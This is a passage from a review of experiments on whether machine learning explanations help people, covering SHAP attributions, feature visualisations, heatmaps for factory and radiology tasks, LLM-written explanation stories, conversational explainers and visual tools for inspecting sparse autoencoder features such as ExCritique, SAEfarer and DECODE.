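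The result with visible attributions is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so a person can roughly recalculate the output by adding the bars, without knowing how alcohol affects a wine's rating. This is a mild form of the leak that Colin and colleagues wanted to prevent. The benefit that remained after the explanations were removed is better evidence that people learned something about the model.

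To estimate which strategy each online participant used, Rawshan and colleagues built a model of human memory. It gives each remembered case the weight

w = exp(−αd) / √t,

where d is how much the case differs from the new one, α is how sharply the person distinguishes cases, and t is the time since the person saw it. The chance of choosing a label is that label's share of the total weight. Suppose someone remembers two equally similar cases, one with label 1 from a minute ago and one with label 2 from four minutes ago. The weights are in the ratio of 1 to ½, so the person chooses label 1 with a probability of two thirds. Each strategy changes which attributes count towards d or replaces the comparison with a sum.

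According to this model, 22 to 35 per cent of sessions with unsigned scores fitted the strategy that ignores the explanation, depending on the dataset. Another 37 to 39 per cent fitted the adding strategy, which was the most accurate. About 14 per cent of participants were best described as answering at random. These shares are estimates based on 18 answers per session. The memory model matched people's answers more closely than three standard machine learning models did, but for signed attributions, two of the standard models scored better on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

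Rawshan and colleagues also ran the experiment on simulated participants. With more attributes per case, they predicted worse without an explanation but better with signed attributions. The researchers treat such results as hypotheses to test on people. Still, the results suggest that experiments with five attributes may understate how much people need help with a realistic table.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

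Researchers can also ask people to predict how a single unit inside a network will respond. A common explanation of a unit is a *feature visualisation*, an image made by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. In theory, these images isolate what causes the response, whereas photographs that activate the unit may be ambiguous because, for example, a dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face.

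*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic images with photographs as explanations of what activates a unit in a network. Participants saw example images that activated a unit of Inception v1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. In a laboratory study with ten people, they were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images, 92 per cent with photographs, and close to 50 per cent without examples. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. In a second study with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72 against 91 per cent, and there was no significant difference between people who were familiar with such networks and people who were not.

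Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too, though Borowski and colleagues reply that engineers want to know how units respond to natural images. Synthetic images are supposed to show what causes a unit to activate, and asking people about causes tests this more fairly. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) did so with 323 people online in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered by a plain square, and asked which would still activate the unit strongly. People chose correctly 60 per cent of the time without examples. Synthetic images raised this slightly, to 67 per cent, about the same as photographs or other alternatives (66 to 67 per cent).

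Larger and newer networks did not make the task easier. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. For every network, people did better with photographs, scoring about 80 per cent, than with synthetic images. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception v1. This fits poorly with Cammarata's report that nearly all the last-layer neurons in his modernised Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but he examined a different network and studied its neurons closely, while the people in this experiment saw only a few example images.

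Even the 80 per cent came from an easy test, in which people chose between the images that activate a unit most and least in the whole of ImageNet. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell close to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy in the first test were not always easy in the harder one. Detection scores for descriptions of neurons have a similar weakness when the inactive passages are random text. In both cases, people or language models can recognise a unit's strongest responses without understanding its ordinary behaviour.

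Testing people on every unit in Inception v1 would cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann and colleagues published their data to help others develop automated measures that match human results. Two obvious candidates, how rarely a unit was active and how concentrated its response was within an image, did not predict how well people understood the unit.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from experiments in which experts did a version of their own job. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw a score from an AI, and a random half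 also saw a heatmap of possible defects or lesions.

Balanced accuracy here gives equal weight to sound cases and defective ones:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Workers: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |

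With the heatmaps, balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the workers (standard error 2.2) and 4.7 points for the radiologists (standard error 1.8). The workers' median error rate fell to a fifth of its previous level, and neither group took longer per image. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms but did not find more lesions.

People can gain from a heatmap by accepting correct advice more often or by rejecting wrong advice more often. Senoner and colleagues report both:

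| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Workers followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Workers overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. A typical worker therefore gained about ten correct answers by following more of the correct predictions, and about half an answer by overruling more of the wrong ones. The radiologists gained about four answers by following more correct predictions, but lost a third of an answer by overruling fewer wrong ones. Almost all the benefit came from people accepting correct predictions they would otherwise have rejected. Someone who inspects a model for faults needs to notice when it is wrong. The two experiments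 disagree about whether explanations help with that, and each result depends on about five images.

The improvement is still real and valuable for people who make decisions with an AI, but its size in other settings is less certain. When the same team repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it, heatmaps added 6.3 points. An earlier study they cite found a gain of only 1.5 points, perhaps because its participants also saw deliberately biased models and trusted the AI less. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) had already reported that explanations could more than double people's productivity in checking a model's outputs.

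### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks seem to explain much of the variation in results. When a heatmap highlights the spot on a circuit board where a component is missing, a worker can see that it is missing. The snow behind a wolf is just as easy to recognise. In these cases, knowing where to look is almost enough. With the foxes, people knew where to look but not what to look for. With the random curves, they had to learn what to look for through practice, and many failed to do so.

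Expertise made little difference in some experiments. People familiar with neural networks were no better than others at predicting units, and inexperienced workers gained nearly as much from heatmaps of circuit boards as factory staff did. The factory task included a picture of a faultless board, which may have made up for inexperience. Knowledge of the subject may matter more when an explanation is wrong. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, and the effect was largest for non-experts.

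An explanation can appear helpful on one outcome measure and harmful on another. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise joint accuracy, including an explanation that teaches them nothing, but that explanation will do harm when the AI is wrong. Rawshan and colleagues cite experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which explanations made people worse at detecting a model's mistakes. Researchers who want to show that explanations help people find faults should therefore include many cases where the model fails and report accuracy on those cases separately.

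An experiment should also ask people to find a fault that nobody has pointed out to them. Colin and colleagues cite a study in which participants had to identify the features that biased a model trained on synthetic data. Neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations helped them more than no explanation.

The type of explanation may make less difference than the task. Schuff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of explainable AI in decision support, in which Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation in their effect on performance.

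## Experiments that compare ways of presenting the same information

Most experiments with people compare an explanation with no explanation, or one kind of explanation with another. They can't show whether a picture helps, because the groups receive different information as well as different displays. To test the display, researchers have to give everyone the same information and change only how they present it, as North and Shneiderman did with census figures. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) came close to this with machine learning explanations by comparing a set of coordinated views with a plain table of the same explanations and scores.

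### Nine interviews about scores

ExCritique is a tool for checking explanations written by vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Before building it, Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine people: five research scientists at large technology companies, two professors and two doctoral students. All nine said automated scores were becoming a popular way to judge such texts. The industry researchers used them almost by default, because collecting human ratings takes too long. One professor described comparing the automated scores with human ratings of a small sample. Three of the nine had never had to judge explanations and drew on related work, such as evaluating translations.

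The difficulty came after the scores were computed. One interviewee could only sample examples, and called this "not very satisfactory". Two wanted to see the distribution of the scores, and one wanted the system to explain how it had reached each score. Another trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgement. That is a sensible check on a few examples, but it can't cover the rest, because people use automated scores when they have too many examples to read.

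### Three scores for a written explanation

ExCritique computes three scores between 0 and 1. The first two come from He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*.

- *Visual Fidelity* checks the explanation against the image. A language model turns each visual claim into a yes-or-no question, and a vision-language model answers the questions by looking at the image. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions.
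- *Contrastiveness* checks whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. Software hides every mention of the answer options, and an entailment model then estimates the probability pⱼ that the remaining text implies option j. If p₀ belongs to the chosen answer, the score is p₀ / Σ pⱼ.
- *Concept Attribution*, which Hossain and colleagues added, looks for omissions. A language model lists up to seven visible things that matter for the question, then checks which of them the explanation mentions. The score is the number mentioned divided by the number listed.

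The three scores compare the explanation with the image, the question and the answer options, but not with the calculation that produced the answer, so they do not measure faithfulness. In ExCritique the model writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so an explanation could get three perfect scores and still give reasons that played no part in the choice.

The scores can also disagree. In one example, the question concerns the relationship between a cow and a sheep in a photograph. The model answered that it was symbiotic, but the correct answer was competitive. ExCritique shows the evidence behind each score:

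| Score | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Attribution | 1.000 | The explanation mentions the cow and the sheep |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.333 | The verifier confirmed only a third of the claims |
| Contrastiveness | 0.479 | The text implies "competitive" with probability 0.995 and "symbiotic" with 0.915 |

Concept Attribution is perfect because the explanation names both animals, though naming them does not show how they relate. Visual Fidelity is low partly because claims about grazing and animal relationships depend on general knowledge that no photograph can confirm. The real fault is that the explanation supports two incompatible answers, which is reflected in the Contrastiveness score of 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.479. An engineer could not tell from the three scores alone which one to trust.

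The evidence can also show that a low score is hard to interpret. Another explanation supported the answer "white" for a shirt that was black, and its Contrastiveness score was 0.001. The other two scores confirmed that the explanation was bad. The Contrastiveness score was not good evidence of this, because the software had hidden the colour words and left the entailment model almost nothing to evaluate.

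### Linked views against a table

ExCritique draws a histogram of each score above a projection map that arranges the examples by their visual content. Selecting a range in a histogram filters the map, and clicking on a point opens the image, the explanation and the evidence. In a demonstration, Hossain and colleagues kept only the wrong answers, selected a range in each histogram and were left with 11 examples. One was about the concentration of two solutions, and its explanation had a perfect Contrastiveness score of 1.00.

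The researchers then tested ExCritique with sixteen people who had experience of machine learning, twelve of them doctoral students. Participants tried to find as many faulty explanations or questionable scores as possible. Each person spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style table, using a different dataset each time. The researchers balanced the order of the tools and which dataset was used with each. The table offered the same kinds of information, including the evidence and the overall score distributions. People could sort the table but not filter it or select examples through the charts.

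| Average per person | ExCritique | Table | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples examined | 6.25 | 5.56 | 0.69 (−0.71 to 2.09) |
| Potential issues flagged | 2.44 | 1.69 | 0.75 (0.04 to 1.47) |

Over all sixteen people, this amounts to 39 flags from 100 examinations with ExCritique and 27 from 89 with the table. The difference in the number of examples examined was not statistically significant, so the benefit seems to come from which examples people chose to open. Hossain and colleagues explain that participants using the table jumped between examples more or less at random.

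However, the participants decided what counted as an issue, and nobody verified their decisions, so the extra flags could be real faults or false alarms. The instructions added to this uncertainty by encouraging participants to investigate unusual scores and disagreements between the metrics. ExCritique has ready-made filters for several such combinations of scores, including high Visual Fidelity with low Contrastiveness, so it was well suited to finding the examples the researchers had suggested looking for, whether or not those examples contained more faults.

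Participants felt they understood both the quality of the explanations and the performance of the metrics better with ExCritique than with the table (medians of 6.5 against 5.5 and 6.0 against 5.5, out of 7). Their ratings of efficiency, metric transparency and trust in the metrics did not differ significantly. The result for trust does not count against ExCritique, since people who discover bad scores should trust them less. The result for transparency is unsurprising, because both versions showed how each score arose. The table scored slightly higher on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100 (72.5 against 69.7).

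It is also unclear how much the pictures contributed. One participant valued being able to "filter by multiple criteria", and another needed two clicks for a search that required tedious scrolling in the table. Ordinary spreadsheet programs let users filter by several columns, but the table in this experiment did not allow this. Some participants found the map cluttered, while one considered the distributions the most useful part.

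### The same number under another name

He, Srinivasan and colleagues tested a smaller change of presentation on a task with known answers. Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct. On one dataset, also showing them the product of Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. That gain came from new information, because the model that checks visual claims uses the image, which the participants could not see.

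To test the effect of presentation alone, the researchers kept the scores the same and changed only their labels. Some people saw a score under its correct name, and others saw it under the name of the other score or as a general "AI confidence". The label made almost no difference to people's accuracy. They apparently took any high number as a reason to believe the answer, without considering what it measured. This helps them judge answers when the score tracks correctness, but the cow and sheep example shows that a wrong answer can have a perfect score.

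Descriptions, such as which visual claims had failed the check, worked about as well overall as the numbers they replaced. They helped slightly for Visual Fidelity but reduced accuracy for Contrastiveness. The descriptions also contained details missing from the numbers, so this second comparison did not hold the information completely fixed.

### A chart or a paragraph

Many people find SHAP plots hard to read, and several teams have used language models to turn them into prose. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) calls its versions SHAPstories. GPT-4 receives the case, the prediction and the SHAP values, and writes an account of at most eight sentences.

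Members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2 per cent of cases, although they had no SHAP plot to compare them with. Data scientists, who saw both, found the stories convincing in 77.8 per cent. The data scientists reported more confidence in their own understanding with the stories in only 38.9 per cent of responses, but they expected the stories to have that effect on a general audience in 91.7 per cent.

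Martens and colleagues measured comprehension separately. They asked 68 people four kinds of question about a model's loan decisions, once with a story and once with a plot, using a different applicant each time:

| Question | Story | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
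| Decide on the loan (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The gain on the first question is large, but it comes partly from the study's design. The instructions to GPT-4 required every story to end with a summary, so readers could look for the option that resembled the last lines. The second question tests understanding better, but its p-value of 0.029 is from a one-sided test and would be about 0.06 on a two-sided one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values are an unreliable guide to what happens when a feature changes, so some correct answers may have come from general knowledge about loans. The third difference was not significant, and people took 10.6 per cent longer with the stories.

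A story also doesn't contain quite the same information as the corresponding plot. GPT-4 had to leave out the less important features, and it could make mistakes. In one example from Martens and colleagues, the applicant rents a home, but the story says that he lives in his own house. Five data scientists complained that the stories made assumptions beyond the facts. This is a serious drawback for finding faults, because GPT-4 was told to write a "plausible" story, and a language model can supply a plausible reason for a pattern that makes no sense.

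Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, compared SHAP plots with stories about house prices, using 379 valid questionnaires. Each story gives the prediction, the features behind it and a conclusion, in that order. Respondents rated the stories slightly easier to understand, at 3.86 against 3.71 out of 5 for questions about why the model had not given a different price. They also rated the stories more coherent and closer to common sense. The stories included SHAP plots, so the comparison shows the effect of adding text to a plot rather than replacing the plot with text.

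No question in that survey tested whether participants had understood the model. In one of the paper's examples, the number of rooms had the largest effect on the prediction for a house, and lowered it. One language model's conclusion mentions this negative influence, but another's lists rooms among the main factors behind a "higher prediction". A reader could find the second text clear and still wrongly think that the number of rooms raised the prediction.

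Other studies also find that adding text to charts improves ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanation charts with and without generated text. Perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales, with the largest gains among people who knew least about such charts. The researchers did not measure actual comprehension. According to *ContextualSHAP* (2025), experts saw little difference between generic text and text tailored to the context, because they could read the SHAP output directly.

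Evidence on decisions is less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or exam results with an AI's help. Adding a written explanation to the AI's prediction did not significantly change their accuracy, but it made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as readers, using text that only restated SHAP values and performance figures already on display. They judged the size of a forecast's error correctly 39.2 per cent of the time with the text and 41.7 per cent without it. The experiment still needs repeating with people.

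### Conversation or fixed answers

A conversation lets people ask for the part of an explanation they need. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave people the same five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, either as tabs on a dashboard or through a chat. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group got the advice without explanations. Some chats offered a menu of questions, and another used GPT-4 to answer questions that users phrased themselves.

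According to the abstract, people understood the system better with the chat than with the dashboard, but the tests showed no significant difference in how well people felt they understood it. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on the objective measure, which compared the three features each person had relied on with SHAP's ranking. That measure is debatable, because someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would also score badly.

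When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, those with no explanations kept their correct answer 57 per cent of the time on average. This fell to 29 per cent with the dashboard, 23 per cent with the basic menu chat and 11 per cent with the GPT-4 chat. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person's figure depends on very few decisions, and the GPT-4 group was added later, outside the registered plan. Still, the dashboard and the GPT-4 chat drew on the same explanation methods, and people with the chat were significantly less likely to reject the AI's wrong advice.

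Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested fault-finding directly. They trained an additive model to predict bicycle rentals, using too little data on purpose, so that it learned implausible patterns such as higher demand in strong wind. All 42 participants saw the curves showing how each feature affected the prediction. Half could question an assistant based on a language model, and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers. They practised on sixteen cases with feedback, then worked without any assistance:

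| Measure | Conversation | Fixed answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Regions of large error identified | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Both groups predicted better than the model and found its weak regions about twice as often as guessing would. Researchers rarely test whether people can use pictures to find faults whose locations the researchers already know. The test doesn't show that the pictures were responsible for the results, because all participants had them, received feedback and could use common sense about the weather.

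A larger sample could change the result more than Kruschel and colleagues expect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in prediction error, calculated from the published averages and test statistic, runs from about 10 rentals in favour of conversation to about 15 against it. By comparison, the participants' advantage over the model was only 21 rentals.

### Small samples, short sessions and home-made tools

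ExCritique's result is similarly imprecise. Its interval of 0.04 to 1.47 extra flags is consistent with almost no benefit and with nearly twice as many flags as with the table. Hossain and colleagues tested two measures of performance, and the p-value of 0.04 is above the 0.025 threshold that the usual correction for two tests would set. Sixteen people are enough to reveal usability problems and very large effects, but too few to estimate a moderate effect.

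The sessions were also short, with ten minutes to work with three unfamiliar metrics after a demonstration of about five minutes and some time to try the tool. Hossain and colleagues expect ExCritique's advantage to grow with practice, and one participant agreed, but nobody measured this. Novelty may also have helped ExCritique, since people sometimes enjoy a new interface more than a familiar one. Only a study lasting weeks could show whether engineers still open the map once they know which filters they need.

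Most of these researchers also tested something they had built. Hossain and colleagues designed the tool, the table and the task, and the moderator who recorded the issues could see which interface was on the screen. The two versions had neutral names, but it was still clear which was more elaborate. Researchers who test their own tools do not always get favourable results, as both conversational experiments show. Their involvement still makes the choice of comparison important, and a table without filters is a weak baseline.

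A stronger experiment would combine ExCritique's comparison with faults known in advance, as in the bicycle study. Researchers could put faulty explanations and scores into the data beforehand, then count each flag as a hit or a false alarm. A third group with filters but no charts would show what the charts add.

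## Case studies: visual tools for inspecting models

Hossain and colleagues compared ExCritique with a table, but most designers of visual tools evaluate them with case studies. The designers, or a few specialists they invite, use the tool on one model and report what they found. These studies show how people combine explanations, scores and pictures in a real investigation. They are weaker evidence that the tool was needed, because the designers usually choose the case and nobody investigates the same case by another method.

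### Editing one record and comparing two models

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes software from Google for testing a trained model without writing code for every question. Each record appears as a dot, and users can arrange and colour the dots by any input feature or by whether the prediction was correct. Users can open a record, change a value and run the model again. They can also look up the most similar record that received a different prediction.

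In the paper's main example, two models predict whether people in census data earn at least $50,000 a year. The tool plots one model's scores against the other's, so people who get similar scores from both lie near the diagonal. The user selects somebody far from the diagonal and examines how capital gains affect each model's prediction. The user can then change that person's capital gains and rerun the models to see how the predictions change, which SHAP values do not reliably predict.

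*Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a tool developed at Uber, also starts from disagreement between models. An engineer might select the cases that a new model gets wrong and an older one gets right. A second view compares the input features of these cases with those of other cases, to suggest what is unusual about them. The engineer then changes the model or its inputs, retrains it and checks whether the errors disappear. Zhang and colleagues warn that an unusual feature may not be the cause of the errors, so this last step is necessary even though it can be slow and expensive.

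Both tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work with almost any model. Newer tools add explanations and scores, which can be wrong, so users have more to check.

### Four explanations of one forest

Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of attributions for the same prediction, and in 68 per cent of responses people judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed. VisAgreement is an interactive tool for examining such disagreements. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues say it handles only local attributions, so their own tool, XALIGN, adds rules. XALIGN draws the red and blue grid described at the start of the report separately for TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME. The size of a square shows the rule count, and the colour of a cell shows the average attribution for the test cases in its range of values.

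A forest of 200 trees trained on the German credit data classified 76 per cent of 300 test applicants correctly. The grids show what pushes the prediction towards "bad credit risk". All three attribution methods and the rules link savings below 100 marks to bad risk, and they broadly agree on long loans and large ones. For applicants with other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agree with each other, but the rules show the opposite effect. For age, TreeSHAP and LIME associate the youngest applicants with higher risk and several older groups with lower risk, while KernelSHAP shows little effect except among the youngest.

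TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values for the same forest, so the difference between their results for age must come from how each method calculates them. We can therefore learn little about the forest from this difference.

The conflict over instalment plans is harder to interpret, but a second case study suggests a possible cause. Its forest uses data on 2,148 weather events from late 2020 to predict whether cloud ice appears in a weather model, in observations or in both. The lowest altitude of an event has large squares for all three classes, but its heatmap is mostly pale. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues attribute such mismatches to splits deep in the trees, which enlarge the squares even if few events reach them. Opposite effects on different events could also cancel out and leave a cell pale, as they can flatten a partial dependence curve.

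A conflict shown in XALIGN may therefore mean only that two explanations measure different things. To find out how the forest uses instalment plans, an analyst could change that entry for all 300 applicants and rerun the forest, but the case study does not include such a test. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about the feature and leave correcting the data, rules or model for future work.

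Two visualisation specialists and one meteorologist tried the tool on the weather data. All three strongly agreed that they would use it on other datasets, and agreed that they could identify the features driving a prediction. They also expected it to keep them from trusting a model too much, but the study did not test this with wrong predictions. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who knew less about explanation methods, had more trouble relating the rules to the attributions, which is a drawback because the tool relies on subject experts to decide which explanation is plausible.

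### Finding one learned feature among thousands

Unlike a credit dataset, which has twenty input features with familiar names, a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of learned features without names, so the user first has to decide which to look at.

Neuronpedia, the public website that supplied the scores Chen examined, gives each feature its own page. According to its guide, *SAE Features*, each page shows the passages that activate the feature most strongly and the tokens the feature makes more or less likely. Many pages also have a description written by a language model, sometimes with a score out of 100. Users can test whether a feature responds to their own text, vote on descriptions and add better ones. The feature on one page makes tokens such as "explanation", "explaining" and "understanding" more likely. The tokens it makes less likely, such as "trial" and "codes", have no obvious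 theme. The feature is active on 0.046 per cent of tokens, or about 1,450 of the 3.1 million in the page's sample.

A feature page helps a user find out what one feature does, but the user has to find the right page first. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions inside models, either by the meaning of their descriptions or by running text through a model. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists tools for *steering*, which means changing a model's output by strengthening a feature.

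*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a concept that the user names. It compares the user's words with the descriptions of all features in the autoencoders for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. It then counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best matches come from each layer, ranks the layers by each count and averages the three ranks. The user chooses a layer, finds the matching features on a projection map and tests them with new text and by steering the model.

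In one case, a ConceptViz user searched for "plant" and found a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool plots each sample passage by how strongly it activates the feature and how similar it is to the description. One passage that used "plant" to mean a factory activated the feature strongly but had little similarity to the description, so the feature was responding at least partly to the word itself. When the user strengthened the feature, the model mentioned more plants when continuing a sentence about a garden, so the botanical meaning mattered too.

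The factory passage shows how a picture can expose a misleading description. However, the search relies on the same descriptions, so it may miss a feature that responds to plants but is described as something else. Li and colleagues also had twelve students use the tool, and the average rating on every question was between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. The students had no other tool for comparison, and the results do not include how many of them found a correct feature.

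Someone who has no particular concept in mind needs an overview instead. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool meant to help users find the main concepts, the rare ones and the relationships between them. It arranges 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2 on maps at several levels of detail. Selecting a point on a coarse map opens the group of features it represents. One point for symbols and markers opened into 20 features, which separated into programming symbols, placeholders and list separators. Within a cluster on punctuation, the developers found a feature for dashes and list markers.

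All these maps place features by the wording of their descriptions, so a "rare" concept is one with an unusual description, and its feature may still be active often. In crowded areas, features can have nearly the same description, as several SmolLM2 features do (roughly "decorative symbols that mark menus and lists"). The map does not show whether the autoencoder learned one concept several times or the language model described different features in the same vague words. The developers' own exploration is the only evidence for the tool so far.

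Flattening the data adds further errors. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) links a projection map to a second view that is less affected by these errors. The software covers the original high-dimensional points with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node and connects two nodes if their balls share a point. In one example, two features related to music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, and the second view put them in the same node, but the projection map distorted their closeness. Features that seem unrelated on a map may therefore be close in the original space, so it helps to check the original distance.

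The tool closest to ordinary fault-finding is SAEfarer, which Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, designed for models that sort texts into classes. Their example sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science and technology, and its autoencoder has 6,144 features. The user selects an error, such as science articles that the model labels as business. SAEfarer then ranks the features by

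(articles with this error that activate the feature) / (all articles that activate the feature).

If a feature is active in 50 articles and the model makes this error in 20 of them, the feature scores 40 per cent. The user can then read the passages that activate it to see what the articles have in common.

The ranking shows which features accompany an error but not whether they cause it, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. It also counts weak activations as much as strong ones, although the weak ones are often less coherent. One feature was most active on the Space Shuttle but also responded weakly to "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. Rare features can also coincide with errors by chance. If the model misclassifies one article in ten, a feature that is unrelated to errors and active in only five articles has a 0.9 per cent chance of coinciding with three or more. Among 1,000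 such features, about nine would wrongly appear to explain errors.

Five doctoral students explored the news model for half an hour each. Some found features with high error rates and thought the model's confusion looked reasonable. They couldn't tell whether the model or the label in the dataset was wrong, because SAEfarer showed only a few words around each active token. A user may therefore blame the model for a fault in the data. These students asked to see whole articles, which is the "details-on-demand" step in Shneiderman's routine.

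### DECODE: is the feature or its description at fault?

A description can score low because the language model described a good feature badly, or because the feature responds to an incoherent mixture of things that no description could capture accurately. The first problem requires a better description, while the second requires a better autoencoder. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to distinguish the two and tried it on all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B.

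Each feature comes with 20 passages, five from each quarter of its activation strengths, so users see weak responses as well as strong ones. Three language models, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each describe the feature. Every description has a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score, which makes nine scores per feature. For the embedding score, software converts the description and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how reliably the description is closer to passages that activate the feature than to random ones.

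To measure whether the three descriptions agree, the software splits them into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. It then computes

Sₖ = [(|Eₖ| − 1) / (N − 1)] · Σ w, and then S = (1/N) · Σ Sₖ.

N is the number of language models that write descriptions, here three, and |Eₖ| is the number that contributed to group k. Each phrase has a weight w of 1 divided by the number of phrases the same model wrote, so longer descriptions do not count for more. Suppose Llama writes "frozen food" and "cold storage", GPT writes "food kept frozen" and Gemini writes "winter weather". The two phrases about frozen food form a group with a total weight of ½ + 1 = 1.5. Two of the three models contributed, so the group's score is ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. Each of the other two phrases is alone in its group and scores zero, so the overall agreement is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25. If Gemini had written "frozen meals" instead,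 the agreement would be 2.5 / 3 = 0.83.

The user then works through three stages, each with its own set of coordinated views:

1. *Do two features divide one concept arbitrarily?* The tool finds features with similar decoder directions and shows their passages together. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and seemed to leave out only "state", which activated another feature. An expert labelled this pair *incoherent splitting*, a fault in the autoencoder.
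2. *Do the descriptions fit the passages?* The user reads the passages, looks for a pattern and compares it with the groups of phrases and the scores. If they match, the feature is *well explained*.
3. *If not, what went wrong?* If the passages share a word form or a topic that the descriptions leave out, the fault is *missed syntax* or *missed context*, and it lies in the descriptions. If the passages have no common pattern, the fault is *noisy activation*, and it lies in the autoencoder.

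Nobody can do this by hand for 16,384 features, so a classifier learns from the user's labels and labels the rest. It represents each feature by eleven numbers summarising its scores, agreement and activity, and each pair in the first stage by eight numbers. The tool first gives the user 20 or 30 typical examples to label, then suggests those with the most uncertain predictions. Towards the end, it suggests cases where the predictions of two other classifiers differ from the first classifier's. A chart shows how many predictions change after each round of labelling. When few change, the user can let the classifier label the remaining features.

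Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability each completed the process in about two hours. They assigned 138, 167 and 168 labels by hand, including provisional ones. The final numbers of features were:

| Category | Where the fault lies | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None found | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
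| Noisy activation | Autoencoder | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed context | Description | 731 (4%) | 243 (1%) | 590 (4%) |
| Missed syntax | Description | 70 (0.4%) | 1,187 (7%) | 820 (5%) |
| Incoherent splitting | Autoencoder | 57 (0.3%) | 18 (0.1%) | 42 (0.3%) |

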